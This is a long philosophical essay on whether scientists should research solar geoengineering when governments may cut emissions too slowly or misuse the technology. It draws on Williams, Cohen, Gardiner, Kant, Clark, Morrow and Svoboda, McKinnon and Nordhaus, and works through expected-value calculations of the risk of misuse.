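Williams thought that George would be right to refuse. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, which differs from our responsibility for what we fail to stop others from doing. Utilitarians ignore this difference. On their view, George must treat his opposition to these weapons as one preference among many, and set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better consequences. Williams held that a person who reasoned like this would lose his integrity,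 because his actions would no longer come from his own convictions. Counting George's distress among the bad consequences does not answer this objection. George is distressed because he thinks the work is wrong, and a utilitarian who thinks it right must regard that distress as confused.

The obvious reply is that the people the weapons will kill might fairly ask why George's convictions matter more than their lives. Williams did not claim that integrity always takes priority. In his companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, will shoot one himself. Williams thought that Jim probably should, but denied that the numbers made this obvious. On his view, George must consider what other people are likely to do, but those predictions alone do not determine what he should do.

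A scientist who thinks it wrong for anyone to cool the planet deliberately could refuse a post in a geoengineering laboratory on George's grounds, even if the post would otherwise go to an enthusiast. But most people who raise the moral hazard objection don't object to studying aerosols as such, and would welcome the research if governments could be trusted with it. They oppose it only because they predict that governments will act wrongly, so Williams's argument gives them little support.

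It may even support the other side. A climate scientist who has spent her career looking for ways to protect people from extreme heat might be told to stop because ministers would abuse her results. She could complain, as Williams does on George's behalf, that other people's bad projects are being allowed to cancel hers. The complaint has some force, but less than George's, because he would have to help make weapons, while she would only have to refrain from doing something. And if we are specially responsible for what we do ourselves, she has particular reason to care about what others will do with what she has made.

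### When the wrongdoer makes the argument

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed the "interpersonal test" for arguments that rely on somebody's expected conduct. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), he illustrated it with a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. A family friend could offer this argument in good faith, but the kidnapper cannot, because he is the one who makes the second premise true. Cohen used the test mainly against the claim that taxes on high earners should fall because they would then work harder and so benefit the poor. He asked how high earners could say this to the poor when they could work just as hard at the old tax rate.

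Clark thinks the debate about geoengineering research should assume that powerful people will go on pursuing their own interests, but she uses the test to limit who may rely on that assumption. The head of a fossil fuel company cannot coherently reason that since people like her will keep delaying the energy transition, the world should study geoengineering. Her own conduct helps make the premise true. Clark warns her readers, whom she takes to be well educated and fairly powerful, against the same mistake.

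One might object that an argument's soundness cannot depend on who is speaking. The parents should probably pay, whoever advises them to. Cohen can accept this, because he claimed only that an argument that fails when certain people make it does not provide a "comprehensive justification" of the policy. The kidnapper's own conduct still needs a justification, which the argument does not provide. So if the executive's argument is otherwise sound, scientists may act on its conclusion. They should also tell her that her premise implies that she herself ought to stop causing delay.

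The test is harder to apply when the speaker is one wrongdoer among many. If one company changed its ways, the others might still delay the transition, and the executive's prediction about the industry would remain true. Like Enoch's panel member, she could then treat the others' conduct as given, but not her own. The same goes for a scientist in a high-emitting country, who bears a small part of the responsibility for its emissions but cannot reduce them alone.

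In *Who May Geoengineer?* (Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment, 2017), Patrick Taylor Smith argues that who may *use* the technology depends on who did wrong. He thinks risky geoengineering would almost certainly violate somebody's rights, but might be a case of "dirty hands", or doing wrong for the sake of a great good. In his view, the states mainly responsible for forcing the choice between geoengineering and severe climate harm may not make that choice unless the people they have harmed appoint them to. A group of low-emitting countries badly exposed to climate change could make it, provided they listened to complaints from the rest of the world, shared the risks fairly and compensated those they hurt.

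This goes well beyond Cohen, who never said that wrongdoers are barred from carrying out the policy. It could also hurt the people it is meant to respect, if the only states able to run a programme safely were large emitters. Smith's exception deals with that in principle, but it would require the world's most exposed people to appoint someone collectively, and they have no way to do so.

### A generation that expects to fail

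Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, examines the argument that made geoengineering research respectable. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen put it forward in 2006, after a period in which global emissions had risen by almost 30% in fifteen years. Gardiner names it the Arm the Future Argument:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change, but there has been little progress and there is little reason to expect more.
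2. If this continues, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, so they should choose it.
4. They will not be able to choose it unless serious research begins soon.
5. Therefore, serious research should begin now.

Advocates of the argument usually say that "we" may face this choice, but Gardiner points out that the word covers two groups. The present generation is failing to cut emissions, but a later one would probably face the choice, since most writers do not expect the emergency before the second half of the century. He thinks preparing for an emergency that your own wrongdoing will cause is morally very different from preparing for other emergencies.

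Cohen's test shows the difference if the present generation says to its grandchildren, "We are not going to cut emissions as we should, so you will need a way to cool the planet, and we are doing you the favour of developing one." The speakers could make their first premise false by cutting emissions. Gardiner argues that people who are at fault for putting others in danger owe them more than a harmful way out. They might owe a large compensation fund or a worldwide programme for refugees, or they might have to try risky geoengineering on themselves first. They would owe still more if they had let the crisis develop because they knew that later generations would have to deal with it.

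Gardiner also doubts that it is always decent to make such plans. He borrows from Williams the idea that some options are "unthinkable", and that even treating them as options is dishonourable. To show the idea's appeal, he gives a parallel argument. If emissions stay high, society may collapse, and my family may have to fight or starve. Fighting is the lesser evil, and we will lose unless we prepare. So I should take my children out of school now and train them for combat. Gardiner thinks that someone who devoted himself to this plan today would be evading his responsibilities.

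The parallel is instructive but inexact, because the father prepares to protect his own family, possibly at other people's expense, while geoengineering research might protect the people his generation has wronged. White's treatment of Pierre helps separate good reasons for the research from bad ones. A government that expects to miss its targets may fund research to reduce deaths from heat, because that aim is no reason against cutting emissions on time. It may not fund research so that its oil industry can keep selling for longer, because that aim is a reason against cutting on time, and a government that met its obligations would already have given it up.

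Gardiner has another worry, which adding up costs and benefits would not capture. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis make a mother choose which of her two children will live. Many readers feel that the choice spoils her life even though she was not to blame for it. If some choices do this, forcing one on other people is a special kind of wrong. A later generation that used geoengineering to avert a catastrophe might harm people whom the catastrophe would have spared, and would have to live with having done so. Gardiner acknowledges that the idea is controversial and that Sophie is an extreme case.

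These objections do not show that the research is wrong. Gardiner concludes that the Arm the Future Argument is neither straightforward nor decisive, and his strongest points concern what else the present generation owes. A reckless driver who is going to cause a crash should not congratulate himself for packing bandages, but the people he hits will still need them. The researchers may also be people who have done what they can to reduce emissions. They would not be citing their own expected failure to justify the research, although the government that funds them might be.

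### Gaining by being predictable

If a government's expected misconduct changes what other people ought to do, the government may benefit from a bad reputation. Suppose a government would gain 3 by delaying emissions cuts, and would lose 5 from the extra warming if nobody could cool the planet but only 1 if somebody could. Without geoengineering, delay would leave it 2 worse off than cutting on time, so it would cut. If scientists develop geoengineering whenever they expect delay, delay leaves it 2 better off.

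Scientists should count this effect, as Enoch says, but the objection also concerns fairness. Even if no government changed its behaviour in response, governments that kept their promises would have paid to cut their emissions, while those that broke them would have got others to reduce the damage for them.

Whether a government benefits from a reputation for misusing research depends on what it wants. If scientists plan around expected misuse by not doing the research, a government that hoped to use the research as an excuse gains nothing from its reputation. But a government that wants the research stopped, perhaps because it fears that a rival would deploy the technology, can veto it by convincing scientists that it would misuse their results.

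Scientists could refuse to adjust to bad behaviour at all, as some states refuse to pay ransoms. But if a government delays cutting emissions and scientists withhold a technology that would have helped, the people who suffer most from the heat will mostly not be the ones who chose the delay. The refusal would also deter only governments that know and care about it when they set their climate policy, and few are likely to.

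A better response is to remove the gain from delay without withholding the help. If the delaying government in the example had to pay more than 2 in compensation, it would no longer benefit from delay, even with the technology available. Gardiner's extra liabilities would therefore deter delay as well as serve justice. However, scientists cannot impose them. Other governments or courts would have to, and until they do, the incentive to delay remains.

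### The murderer at the door

Wrongdoers can also exploit people who are predictably good. In a 1797 essay, Immanuel Kant considered a murderer who asks you whether your friend, his intended victim, is hiding in your house. Kant held that if you cannot avoid answering, you must tell the truth. He argued that you cannot be sure how things will turn out. If you say that your friend is not at home, and he has slipped out without your knowing, the murderer may leave and meet him in the street, and you will share the responsibility for his death. Kant thought that if you tell the truth, you have done your duty, and you are not to blame for whatever happens by accident afterward.

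Most people find Kant's view very hard to believe. Gardiner, who replaces the murderer with a Nazi looking for hidden Jews, agrees that telling the truth would seem bizarre. Still, he thinks it is difficult to show that Kant's attitude is irrational, and he observes that many people would feel much as Kant did if they could prevent a great evil only by killing their own grandmother. Kant's point about uncertainty is weaker, because it makes you responsible for an unlikely accident after you lie but not for a murder you fully expect after you tell the truth.

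Christine Korsgaard gave a more sympathetic reply in *The Right to Lie: Kant on Dealing with Evil* (1986). She argued that two of Kant's principles lead to different conclusions about lying to the murderer at the door. The first is to act only on a principle that you could want everyone to act on. Lying is permitted under it, because the murderer assumes that you don't know his plans, so the lie would work even if everyone told it. The second principle, never to treat people merely as means, forbids the lie because nobody can consent to being deceived. Korsgaard proposed that this stricter principle describes how people should live together when others do the same. On her view, someone dealing with evil may depart from it when following it would make her a tool of evil, but she must still satisfy the first principle, and the ideal should still guide what she does.

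This explains how a scientist can take governments' wrongdoing into account without abandoning her standards whenever somebody else does. Normally she should answer a ministry's questions as fully as she can. But if she knows that the ministry wants an estimate of cooling only to excuse a delay in emissions cuts, answering would let it use her for that purpose, and she may turn the work down. Kant's householder lacks that option because he has to say yes or no. Giving the ministry a false estimate would be much harder to justify. Korsgaard's defence of the lie depends on the murderer's hiding his purpose, and many ministries would be open about theirs. A false result in a published paper would also deceive everyone else who relied on it, including governments that meant to use it well.

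## Compliance assumptions in arguments about solar geoengineering research

Arguments about whether anyone should research solar geoengineering depend on predictions about whether governments will cut emissions as they should and whether they would use the technology as they should. These predictions are much broader than that of a scientist who turns down a ministry because it wants an excuse for delay, which concerns only that ministry. People on both sides often leave the broader predictions unstated, and some change them partway through an argument.

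### Full and partial compliance

Full compliance is the assumption that everyone relevant will from now on do what morality requires, and partial compliance is the assumption that some of them will not. Clark applies both terms mainly to the duty to move to clean energy fast enough to meet the Paris goals. She finds both assumptions in a single passage from the US National Academies, whose 2021 report was the first major one to recommend federal funding for geoengineering research. The Academies noted two worries behind the interest in the technology. One, which assumes partial compliance, is that countries might not cut emissions, remove carbon and adapt quickly enough. The other, which does not, is that even a vigorous effort might be too little.

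Someone who assumes full compliance assumes that everyone will act rightly, while a possibilist assumes this only of the person whose duty is in question. Even if everyone acted rightly from today, the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there. David Keith, who led Harvard's solar geoengineering research group, could therefore defend research in 2021 while imagining that countries eliminate their emissions by 2050. Temperatures would soon stop rising but would not fall. Heatwaves and severe storms would continue, the sea would keep rising, and the world's poorest people would suffer most. Clark adds another argument of this kind, which is that if geoengineering allowed a slower transition, countries would have more time to retrain coal workers and rebuild power grids.

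Clark thinks such arguments are useful for setting a goal and for identifying who is to blame if the world misses it. If the technology would be justified as relief for the poor, a government that used it to protect the habits of the rich would be acting wrongly. But the arguments cannot guide what scientists should do now, because they rest on a false assumption. When Clark wrote, existing policies were leading to about 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century, and meeting the 1.5°C goal would have required coal use to fall by around 80% within the decade. Research that would be right if governments used it well may be wrong if they will not, just as Estlund's surgeon should not cut when nobody will stitch the wound, even though the patient would live if somebody did.

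### How likely an outcome has to be

Dropping the assumption of full compliance leaves open how much people may expect of governments or of themselves. *Non-ideal accessibility* (Lawford-Smith 2012) addresses this question with a version of Professor Procrastinate. An assistant, Adam, notices that his professor, David, never finishes the book reviews he agrees to write, so Adam can reasonably decline new ones for him. Lawford-Smith thinks that if Adam may use David's record as evidence, David should be able to use it too. Enoch later used such an assistant to argue nearly the opposite, that the professor and the assistant have different duties.

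She proposes that "ought" implies more than "can". It implies something like "probably succeeding if you try". More exactly, an outcome S is accessible to a person if and only if

P(S | A) > z,

where A is the action open to her that gives S its best chance, and z is a threshold. David is weak-willed, so no intention he forms today makes it likely that he will write the review. Writing it is therefore usually inaccessible to him, and he has no duty to do it. This is close to what securitists say about a procrastinator whose resolutions never last.

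The probability of success needed for a duty to act depends on the stakes. Suppose Lawford-Smith has a 0.4 chance of finishing a marathon if she tries. If her colleagues will give $1,000 to charity when she finishes, she might set the threshold at 0.8, so she has no duty to run. If a kidnapper will kill her four closest friends unless she finishes, she might set it at 0.2, so she must run.

This works for the marathon because trying and failing would leave her friends no worse off than not trying. Research is different. Suppose scientists have a 0.4 chance of persuading governments to accept limits on how they use the results. Because the stakes are very high, the threshold should be low, so the good outcome counts as accessible. But if they do the research and fail to get the limits, governments will misuse it, and the outcome may be worse than if nobody had begun. A low threshold can show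 that an outcome is worth considering, but the possible harm from a failed attempt has to be considered separately.

Lawford-Smith does not excuse people who could succeed but decide not to try, such as someone who drops litter because he cannot be bothered to find a bin. Similarly, she says that China and the United States decided at the Copenhagen climate summit not to cooperate with other states in cutting emissions, and on her account they still ought to have cooperated. She concedes that she therefore cannot say what such countries ought to do instead, for example that they should at least not claim credit for other countries' cuts. Conditional obligation can fill this gap: *given that* they will not cooperate, they ought not to claim the credit.

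Some people think we must go on pursuing justice even when it is plainly out of reach. Southwood and Wiens, in *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, try to explain this without claiming that anyone has a duty to do the impossible. In their example, a repressive state will stone a woman to death in twelve hours, and nothing anyone does can save her. Still, it seems wrong to give up on her. They argue that this cannot be a duty to *try* to save her, because trying means intending to give yourself a chance of success, which is irrational when you know you have none. A duty to bring about the nearest attainable outcome would not be enough, because someone could fulfil it after giving up on saving her. Nor can it be a duty to do one's part in a joint rescue, because such a duty depends on whether others will do theirs.

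Southwood and Wiens conclude that our duty is to *devote* ourselves to saving her. We do this by valuing her rescue and acting on that value in ways that would help if conditions were better, such as protesting and lobbying. These acts honour her as a person even though they will not save her. They think that only values which call for this kind of respect can support such a duty. If the aim is to reduce suffering, we should do whatever will reduce it most.

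A climate campaigner who thinks the 1.5°C goal is lost might keep demanding it out of respect for islanders whose homes will flood. Her persistence may be admirable, and even required, but it gives her no reason to predict that governments will meet the goal. Southwood and Wiens also accept that other considerations can outweigh such duties. If refusing to give up on ending racial discrimination would make people less able to reduce it, they think reducing it matters more. By the same reasoning, loyalty to the 1.5°C goal cannot by itself justify leaving people without protection from the heat.

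Scientists who press for limits on the use of their research may have what Pablo Gilabert calls a dynamic duty, which is a duty to change the circumstances so that something now infeasible becomes feasible, and then to do it. Southwood and Wiens reject this as an account of the woman's case because nobody can change her circumstances, but governments' attitudes to geoengineering can change.

### Morrow and Svoboda's test

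Morrow and Svoboda (2016), in *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, offer a test for policies in a world where many people act unjustly. They borrow clinical theory, an approach to finding workable remedies for particular injustices without first describing a perfectly just society. A policy passes if it would effectively reduce some injustice, is politically feasible, and is morally permissible.

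Morrow and Svoboda define political feasibility relative to a particular advocate. Roughly, a policy is feasible for her if putting in the effort and money morally required of her would give her a reasonable chance of getting it enacted, and if she has those resources. The more good a policy would do, the more effort is morally required. So a government cannot call deep emissions cuts infeasible after a half-hearted attempt. Morrow and Svoboda are especially unwilling to accept this excuse when the obstacle is the speaker's own weakness or corruption.

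Morrow and Svoboda hold that a permissible policy must not do wrong out of proportion to the good it achieves, and must be better than any feasible alternative. It need not be something that people would do in a just world. Punishing criminals, for example, can be right even though there would be no punishment in a world without crime. They therefore reject the objection that geoengineering must be wrong because a just society would never have needed it. They think cooling the planet might be permissible even if it caused occasional droughts, provided that it gave billions of people time to adapt.

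They doubt whether any powerful form of solar geoengineering could be both feasible and permissible. It looks feasible because one strong country or a small coalition could do it without waiting for the rest of the world. It is also cheap compared with replacing fossil fuels. (The published version of Clark's article puts the cost at about 30 billion dollars a year, well above the figure in her earlier draft.) But a small coalition would probably choose the temperature and rainfall that suited its own members, and most of the people affected would have no say. Giving everyone a say would be fairer, but countries with conflicting interests would then have to agree on how much to cool the planet and when.

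Stopping raises a similar difficulty. The longer the cooling goes on, the harder it is to justify, but operators can end it safely only if they phase it out while governments cut emissions. Morrow and Svoboda conclude that clinical theory gives only weak support to solar geoengineering. They find a stronger case for some methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air, whose side effects are mostly local.

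They nonetheless want research on both to continue. Svoboda et al. (2019), in *The potential for climate engineering with stratospheric sulfate aerosol*, go further and see a strong case for continued research on aerosols, especially if researchers study how to reduce the injustice that emissions cause. One can consistently support research while doubting that any use of the technology would pass the test, since research might reveal a use that does. But this position is harder to defend if the research is extensive enough to make deployment possible, because a country could then deploy the technology in a way that fails the test.

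In his review of Svoboda's 2017 book *The Ethics of Climate Engineering*, Katz argues that the test may permit more than Svoboda intends. Svoboda holds that deployment by a few countries would be wrong today, but might be the least bad choice in a future "pessimistic scenario" in which every option involves serious wrongs. Deployment would then have to be temporary and accompany emissions cuts. Katz asks why deployment should fail the test today. Deep emissions cuts by all rich countries would be better, but if they are infeasible, the test excludes them from the comparison, and deployment might already be the best feasible option.

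This is a serious objection, because the test permits more the worse governments behave. Morrow and Svoboda's definition of feasibility provides part of an answer. A high-emitting country cannot remove deep cuts from the comparison by refusing to make them. A coalition of poor countries could leave those cuts out, since it has no power over the high emitters. The same deployment might therefore be permissible for the coalition and wrong for the high emitter.

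### How much less mitigation would count as a failure

Critics of research usually ask whether it would lead governments to cut emissions less. Morrow (2014), in *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, asks why that would be bad, since a technology that promised to work well enough might justify cutting emissions somewhat less. He proposes comparing whole sets of climate policies against a "baseline portfolio", the set governments would choose if nobody did further research on climate engineering. Research does harm if it leads governments to choose a worse set.

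Suppose governments ought to cut emissions by 60% over some period, but would cut them by only 40% without research and 35% with it. They fail in their duty either way. By Morrow's standard, the policies adopted with research may still be better than the baseline if the technology prevents more harm than the extra emissions cause.

The two standards are easy to confuse. We use the 60% to decide whom to blame, while scientists can use the 40% to see what their research would change. In the numerical case, the baseline outcome is worth 6, so by Morrow's standard misused research does harm only if its outcome is worth less than 6.

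Clark points out that slowing the energy transition because a technology might one day limit the damage is morally very different from slowing it when a working technology is already available. If governments cut emissions by only 35% and the research then fails, the world has given up five percentage points of emissions cuts and gained nothing in return. Research programmes begin while it is still uncertain whether the technology will work. Morrow recognises that it is hard to know in advance whether research would lead to a worse set of policies, and he recommends that researchers take precautions against that result.

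### Charges of inconsistency on both sides

Joshua Horton and David Keith gave the best-known defence of research under partial compliance in 2016. Hourdequin (2018), in *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the 'Global Poor'*, sets out their reasoning. Rich countries have gained most from burning fossil fuels, while poor countries will suffer most from the warming. Emissions cuts will not reduce the harm soon, and they raise the price of energy, on which poor people spend a larger share of their money. Adaptation works locally and is expensive, so the rich will get more of it. Solar geoengineering would be cheap and work everywhere. Horton and Keith conclude that there is an obligation to research it for the sake of developing countries, unless more important considerations count against doing so.

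Hourdequin's main objection applies however governments behave, even if they are perfectly benevolent. She argues that Horton and Keith consider only who would gain and who would lose, and neglect who should decide. People in poor countries might care about who controls the climate as well as about the heat. Starting the research on their behalf without asking them risks paternalism. She therefore wants decisions about how to govern the research to be made at the very beginning.

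She also accuses Horton and Keith of inconsistency, in a passage that Clark discusses at length. Horton and Keith assume that rich countries will not help the poor by cutting their own emissions faster or paying for adaptation. She asks why they then expect these countries to put the poor first when developing geoengineering.

Clark answers that Horton and Keith never expected this. They think that countries pursuing their own interests might cool the planet for themselves and help the poor as a by-product. Their argument assumes throughout that rich countries act selfishly. Clark admits that the argument depends on whether cooling chosen by the rich would benefit the poor, and she mentions research suggesting that it could increase the risk of malaria in some developing countries. She suspects that it would still be better for them than unchecked warming.

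The answer rebuts the charge as Hourdequin put it, but Horton and Keith's argument is still somewhat optimistic. They say the poor might benefit "if the intervention was properly designed". A country that cares only about itself has little reason to consider rainfall elsewhere when designing the intervention.

Clark thinks a related charge is stronger. Horton and Keith use selfishness to explain why the world needs geoengineering, but then seem to assume that selfish countries will keep cutting emissions while they use it. If rich countries act only in their own interests, they have even less reason to cut emissions once geoengineering can relieve the heat.

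Clark makes the matching charge against opponents of the technology. In 2022 more than sixty scientists and other academics signed a letter calling for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. They wrote that the current world order "seems unfit" to reach agreements on fair and effective control of it, but that decarbonising the world's economies was feasible "if the right steps are taken". Clark asks why a world order that cannot govern geoengineering should be able to replace its whole energy system in time.

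The signatories could reply that research would make governments behave worse, because voters who saw less climate damage would care less about emissions. Clark finds this plausible but unproven. Cooling might also free money and labour for cutting emissions by reducing what countries spend on adaptation. The signatories could instead drop their optimism about emissions cuts and argue that slow cuts without geoengineering would be better than slower cuts with it. That argument would be consistent, and Clark thinks it frames the choice correctly, but it is not the argument in the letter.

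### When governments can fail at one task and succeed at another

Clark allows people to make different predictions about different tasks if they can justify the difference. She says less about what would justify it. Predictions should be consistent about what governments want and are able to do, but the same motives and abilities can lead to success at one task and failure at another. A government that has missed every emissions target may run an excellent weather service, because the service is cheap and its own voters benefit right away. Governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer while their carbon dioxide emissions kept rising. Few companies made those chemicals and substitutes were available, whereas fossil fuels powered almost the whole economy.

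It helps to separate the tasks that the debate about geoengineering involves.

| Task | Who has to act | For how long | What self-interest favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions fast | Nearly all large emitters | Decades | Leaving the cost to others, unless clean energy is cheaper |
| Starting aerosol injection | One powerful country or a small coalition | A few years | Going ahead, if the heat at home is bad enough |
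| Running it fairly and phasing it out | The operators, together with countries that cut emissions | Decades or centuries | Choosing the climate that suits the operators, and putting off emissions cuts |
| Agreeing not to use it | Every country able to use it | As long as the warming lasts | Refraining while the technology looks riskier than the heat |

Someone can consistently expect governments to fail to cut emissions but succeed in starting aerosol injection, because starting it requires much less of them. It is harder to consistently expect the same governments to run the injections fairly and then phase them out. That would take the patience and cooperation they lacked when they failed to cut emissions, and a safe phase-out would require the emissions cuts themselves.

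The signatories of the letter expect more from governments on clean energy than on running geoengineering, and part of this difference is reasonable. A country can build wind farms on its own and profit from them, but all countries would have to share a single global temperature. Agreeing not to use a technology is also simpler than agreeing on how to use it. These points do not show that governments will meet the Paris goals, which would require large emitters to act quickly and at a cost to themselves.

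The letter has another weakness, related to the dispute between actualists and possibilists. It calls decarbonisation feasible if governments take the right steps, which describes what they *could* do, but its claim that the world order is unfit to control geoengineering sounds like a prediction of what they *would* do. Judging emissions cuts by the first standard and geoengineering by the second favours emissions cuts whatever the facts are. Supporters of research make the reverse mistake when they compare the emissions cuts that governments will really make with the geoengineering programme that governments could ideally run.

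### Assuming that someone will be in charge

In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, Catriona McKinnon accuses prominent researchers of that reverse mistake. Her title combines Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that everything was for the best, with a journalist's nickname for the small circle of leading geoengineering researchers. She is responding to a 2018 paper by Andy Parker and Peter Irvine about termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if operators suddenly stopped a large programme. Parker and Irvine argued that operators would have some months to restart aerosol injection before temperatures rose quickly. They proposed "relatively simple" safeguards: spreading the equipment across several countries, keeping spares ready, and defending it as countries defend power plants and military bases.

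McKinnon replies that these measures are simple only if countries and companies trust one another for decades or longer. Spreading production around the world would not protect the system if one country made the aircraft and another made the nozzles, since losing either would stop it. Spare equipment could even increase the danger. A country that owned a complete backup system would gain control of the world's temperature if the main system failed, so it would have a motive to sabotage the main system.

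Parker and Irvine also calculated that continuing the injections would cost the twenty largest economies more than 1% of their combined output only if the world economy shrank by more than 90%. McKinnon replies that being able to afford the injections does not make governments likely to continue them, since governments could also have afforded to deal with climate change and did not.

McKinnon thinks a much more just world is possible but that nobody can say how likely it is, and she does not claim to know that governments will fail. She argues that when a mistake would be catastrophic and would fall on people other than the decision-makers, the decision-makers should start from the worst cases and may not assume the best. She adapts her conditions for precaution from the philosopher Henry Shue: the possible loss must be massive, people must understand how it could come about and see the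 conditions for it building up, and the cost of preventing it must not be excessive.

This is a good reason to reject Parker and Irvine's word "simple". It is a weaker reason to reject research, because warming with no means of relief meets the same conditions: the loss could be massive, scientists understand how it would happen, and carbon dioxide is still accumulating. McKinnon treats the loss from forgoing research as almost entirely the loss of whatever else it might have taught us. Defenders of research would say that we could also lose the lives of people the technology might have protected. If we start from worst cases, we also need to consider the worst case without the technology.

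### Planning around the powerful

Clark uses the example of a dam to show that what people ought to do depends on how others will act wrongly, not just on whether they will. Ten people need to build a dam before a flood, but five of them will not help. If those five sit drinking coffee, the others should work harder and build it without them. If the five will steal the materials at night and break what the others have built, the others may do better to give up the dam and prepare their own homes.

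A common way to make the prediction more specific is to assume that countries act only in the interests of their current citizens. Clark thinks this is inaccurate because leaders are often corrupt and a country may not have a single interest. She proposes assuming instead that powerful political actors, including politicians, companies and interest groups with unusual influence over policy, will continue to pursue what *they take to be* their own interests. She cites Martin Gilens's finding that policies in the United States tend to fail when the economic elite opposes them, even if most citizens support them. Cohen's test implies that these powerful actors cannot legitimately use this assumption as an excuse.

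Clark then describes two futures. In the first, scientists agree to stop researching aerosol injection. Fossil fuel interests still slow the energy transition, warming goes well beyond 1.5°C, and adaptation mostly protects the rich. Nobody has a quick way to relieve the harm. In the second, governments spend far more on the research than the roughly $100 million allocated worldwide between 2008 and 2021. Powerful actors use the research to slow the transition further. If anyone deploys the technology, they set the temperature to suit the richest economies, and the risks of conflict and termination shock increase.

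She does not choose between these futures or think that consequences alone should decide the matter. She argues that even if research would slow emissions cuts, that does not settle whether to do it. Critics have to show that the future with research would be worse, or give another reason against it, while supporters have to defend research on the assumption that powerful people will misuse it.

Clark's assumption is more realistic than full compliance, but until we know which powerful actors will prevail and what they want, it is compatible with many futures besides the two she describes. Insurers and owners of coastal property, for example, are also powerful, and they may think that rapid emissions cuts are in their interests. Clark accepts this and notes that her futures leave out rules for governing geoengineering, which could change what powerful actors stand to gain. Scientists who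 want limits on the use of their research should therefore look for limits that some powerful group would have its own reasons to defend.

### Recent opposition

Peeters (2025) advises governments to avoid solar geoengineering, partly because he predicts that relying on the technology weakens mitigation. The advice therefore assumes partial compliance. A government that follows it because it expects to neglect its own emissions cuts reasons like Professor Procrastinate when she declines the review.

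Ted Nordhaus opposes solar geoengineering on different grounds. He supported research for years, and as late as 2024 he suggested brightening clouds over the ocean to moderate natural swings in the climate. In Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, he now doubts whether even research is wise. Supporters often describe geoengineering as something to keep for an emergency, but he argues that no clear threshold would show when the emergency had begun. Campaigners already say it has. Aerosols would attract politicians who want to respond without asking voters to pay much, so he thinks politicians are more likely to use them in a fake emergency than in a real one. Stopping suddenly once they had started could compress decades of warming into a few years. He accuses advocates of assuming a level of technical competence and wise global government "that is nowhere to be found".

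Nordhaus can explain why he is fairly optimistic about the climate without geoengineering and very pessimistic about geoengineering, a combination that might look like the inconsistency Clark found in the 2022 letter. He expects emissions to grow more slowly because populations are levelling off and energy is gradually becoming cleaner, and he expects people to cope with the warming because they are getting richer. None of this depends on governments behaving unusually well, as running geoengineering safely would.

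His argument is more open to challenge on accuracy. He holds that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies, and that wealth and technology will continue to protect them. Warming of roughly 3.1°C, which the Royal Society cited in 2025 as the projection under present policies, would severely test that confidence, above all in countries that are still poor. If the damage proved much worse than he expects, forgoing the research would do far more harm than he allows, even if he is right about how governments would use it.

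## Deciding when misuse is likely but not certain

Nordhaus expects governments to handle solar geoengineering badly, and Clark asks defenders of research to assume that powerful people will exploit it. Neither they nor a scientist deciding whether to start a research programme can be certain of misuse. In the original case, good use was worth 10, no research 6 and misuse 0. Everyone knew what governments would do, so only the order of these values mattered. When misuse is only likely, the size of the gaps between the values also matters, as does whether the research itself would make governments behave worse.

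### How likely misuse has to be

Let p be the probability that governments would misuse the research. The expected value of an option is the average of the values it might lead to, weighted by how likely each one is. For the research, that is

10 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 10(1 − p).

Doing no research is worth 6, so research has the higher expected value only if p is below 0.4. A scientist who puts the chance of misuse at 30% should go ahead, because the research then has an expected value of 7. At 70% its expected value is only 3, and she should not. Holding back can be right even when governments are less likely than not to misuse the research. At a 45% chance of misuse, for example, its expected value is 5.5, which is less than 6.

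The threshold depends on how much harm misuse would do. If misused research is worth m, the break-even probability is 4 ÷ (10 − m). Someone who thinks that even misused research would relieve some of the heat might set m at 3, and should support research unless misuse is more than 57% likely. Someone who fears that misuse would lead to war might set m at −10, and a 20% chance of misuse would be enough to cancel the advantage of research. These two people could agree about how governments are likely to behave and still disagree about whether to support research.

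Possibilists can use expected values too. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Michael Zimmerman argued that a person ought to do what is prospectively best, roughly whatever has the highest expected value given her evidence. He relied on an example of Frank Jackson's, in which a doctor can give a patient any of three drugs. The first would partly relieve his condition. One of the other two would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. She ought to give him the first drug, although she knows that one of the others would be better.

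Zimmerman's prospective possibilism ranks the courses of action a person can carry out, and does not mark one down because she is unlikely to finish it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Professor Procrastinate would not write the review if she agreed to it. An actualist who uses expected values will say that agreeing is worth 3, so she ought to decline. A prospective possibilist will say that agreeing *and writing* is worth 10, because whether she writes is up to her. The possibilist does take account of what she cannot control. If a good review had only a 50% chance of getting the student the job, and the outcome would otherwise be worth 0, agreeing and writing would be worth 5, so she ought to decline.

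The scientists cannot control what governments do, so actualists and prospective possibilists will both use p when they evaluate the research. They disagree when the scientists are also unsure what they themselves will do. Suppose the scientists plan to do the research and press for limits on its use, which is worth 8 if governments adopt the limits and 0 if they do not. Governments would be 90% likely to adopt them under steady pressure, but the scientists have only an even chance of keeping up the pressure. For the actualist, the plan is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 8, or 3.6, which is less than the 6 from doing no research. For the prospective possibilist, it is worth 0.9 × 8, or 7.2, so the scientists ought to do the research and keep pressing for limits.

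### When research changes what governments do

These calculations treat the outcome without research as fixed at 6. But the moral hazard objection is about the difference that research makes to emissions cuts, which might be fast or slow with or without it. Suppose governments will mitigate either strongly or weakly, with these values:

| | Strong mitigation | Weak mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 100 | 30 |
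| No research | 90 | 20 |

Research adds 10 whichever level of mitigation governments choose. Strong mitigation adds 70 whether or not there is research. If strong mitigation has a 0.4 chance without research, then doing no research is worth

0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 = 48.

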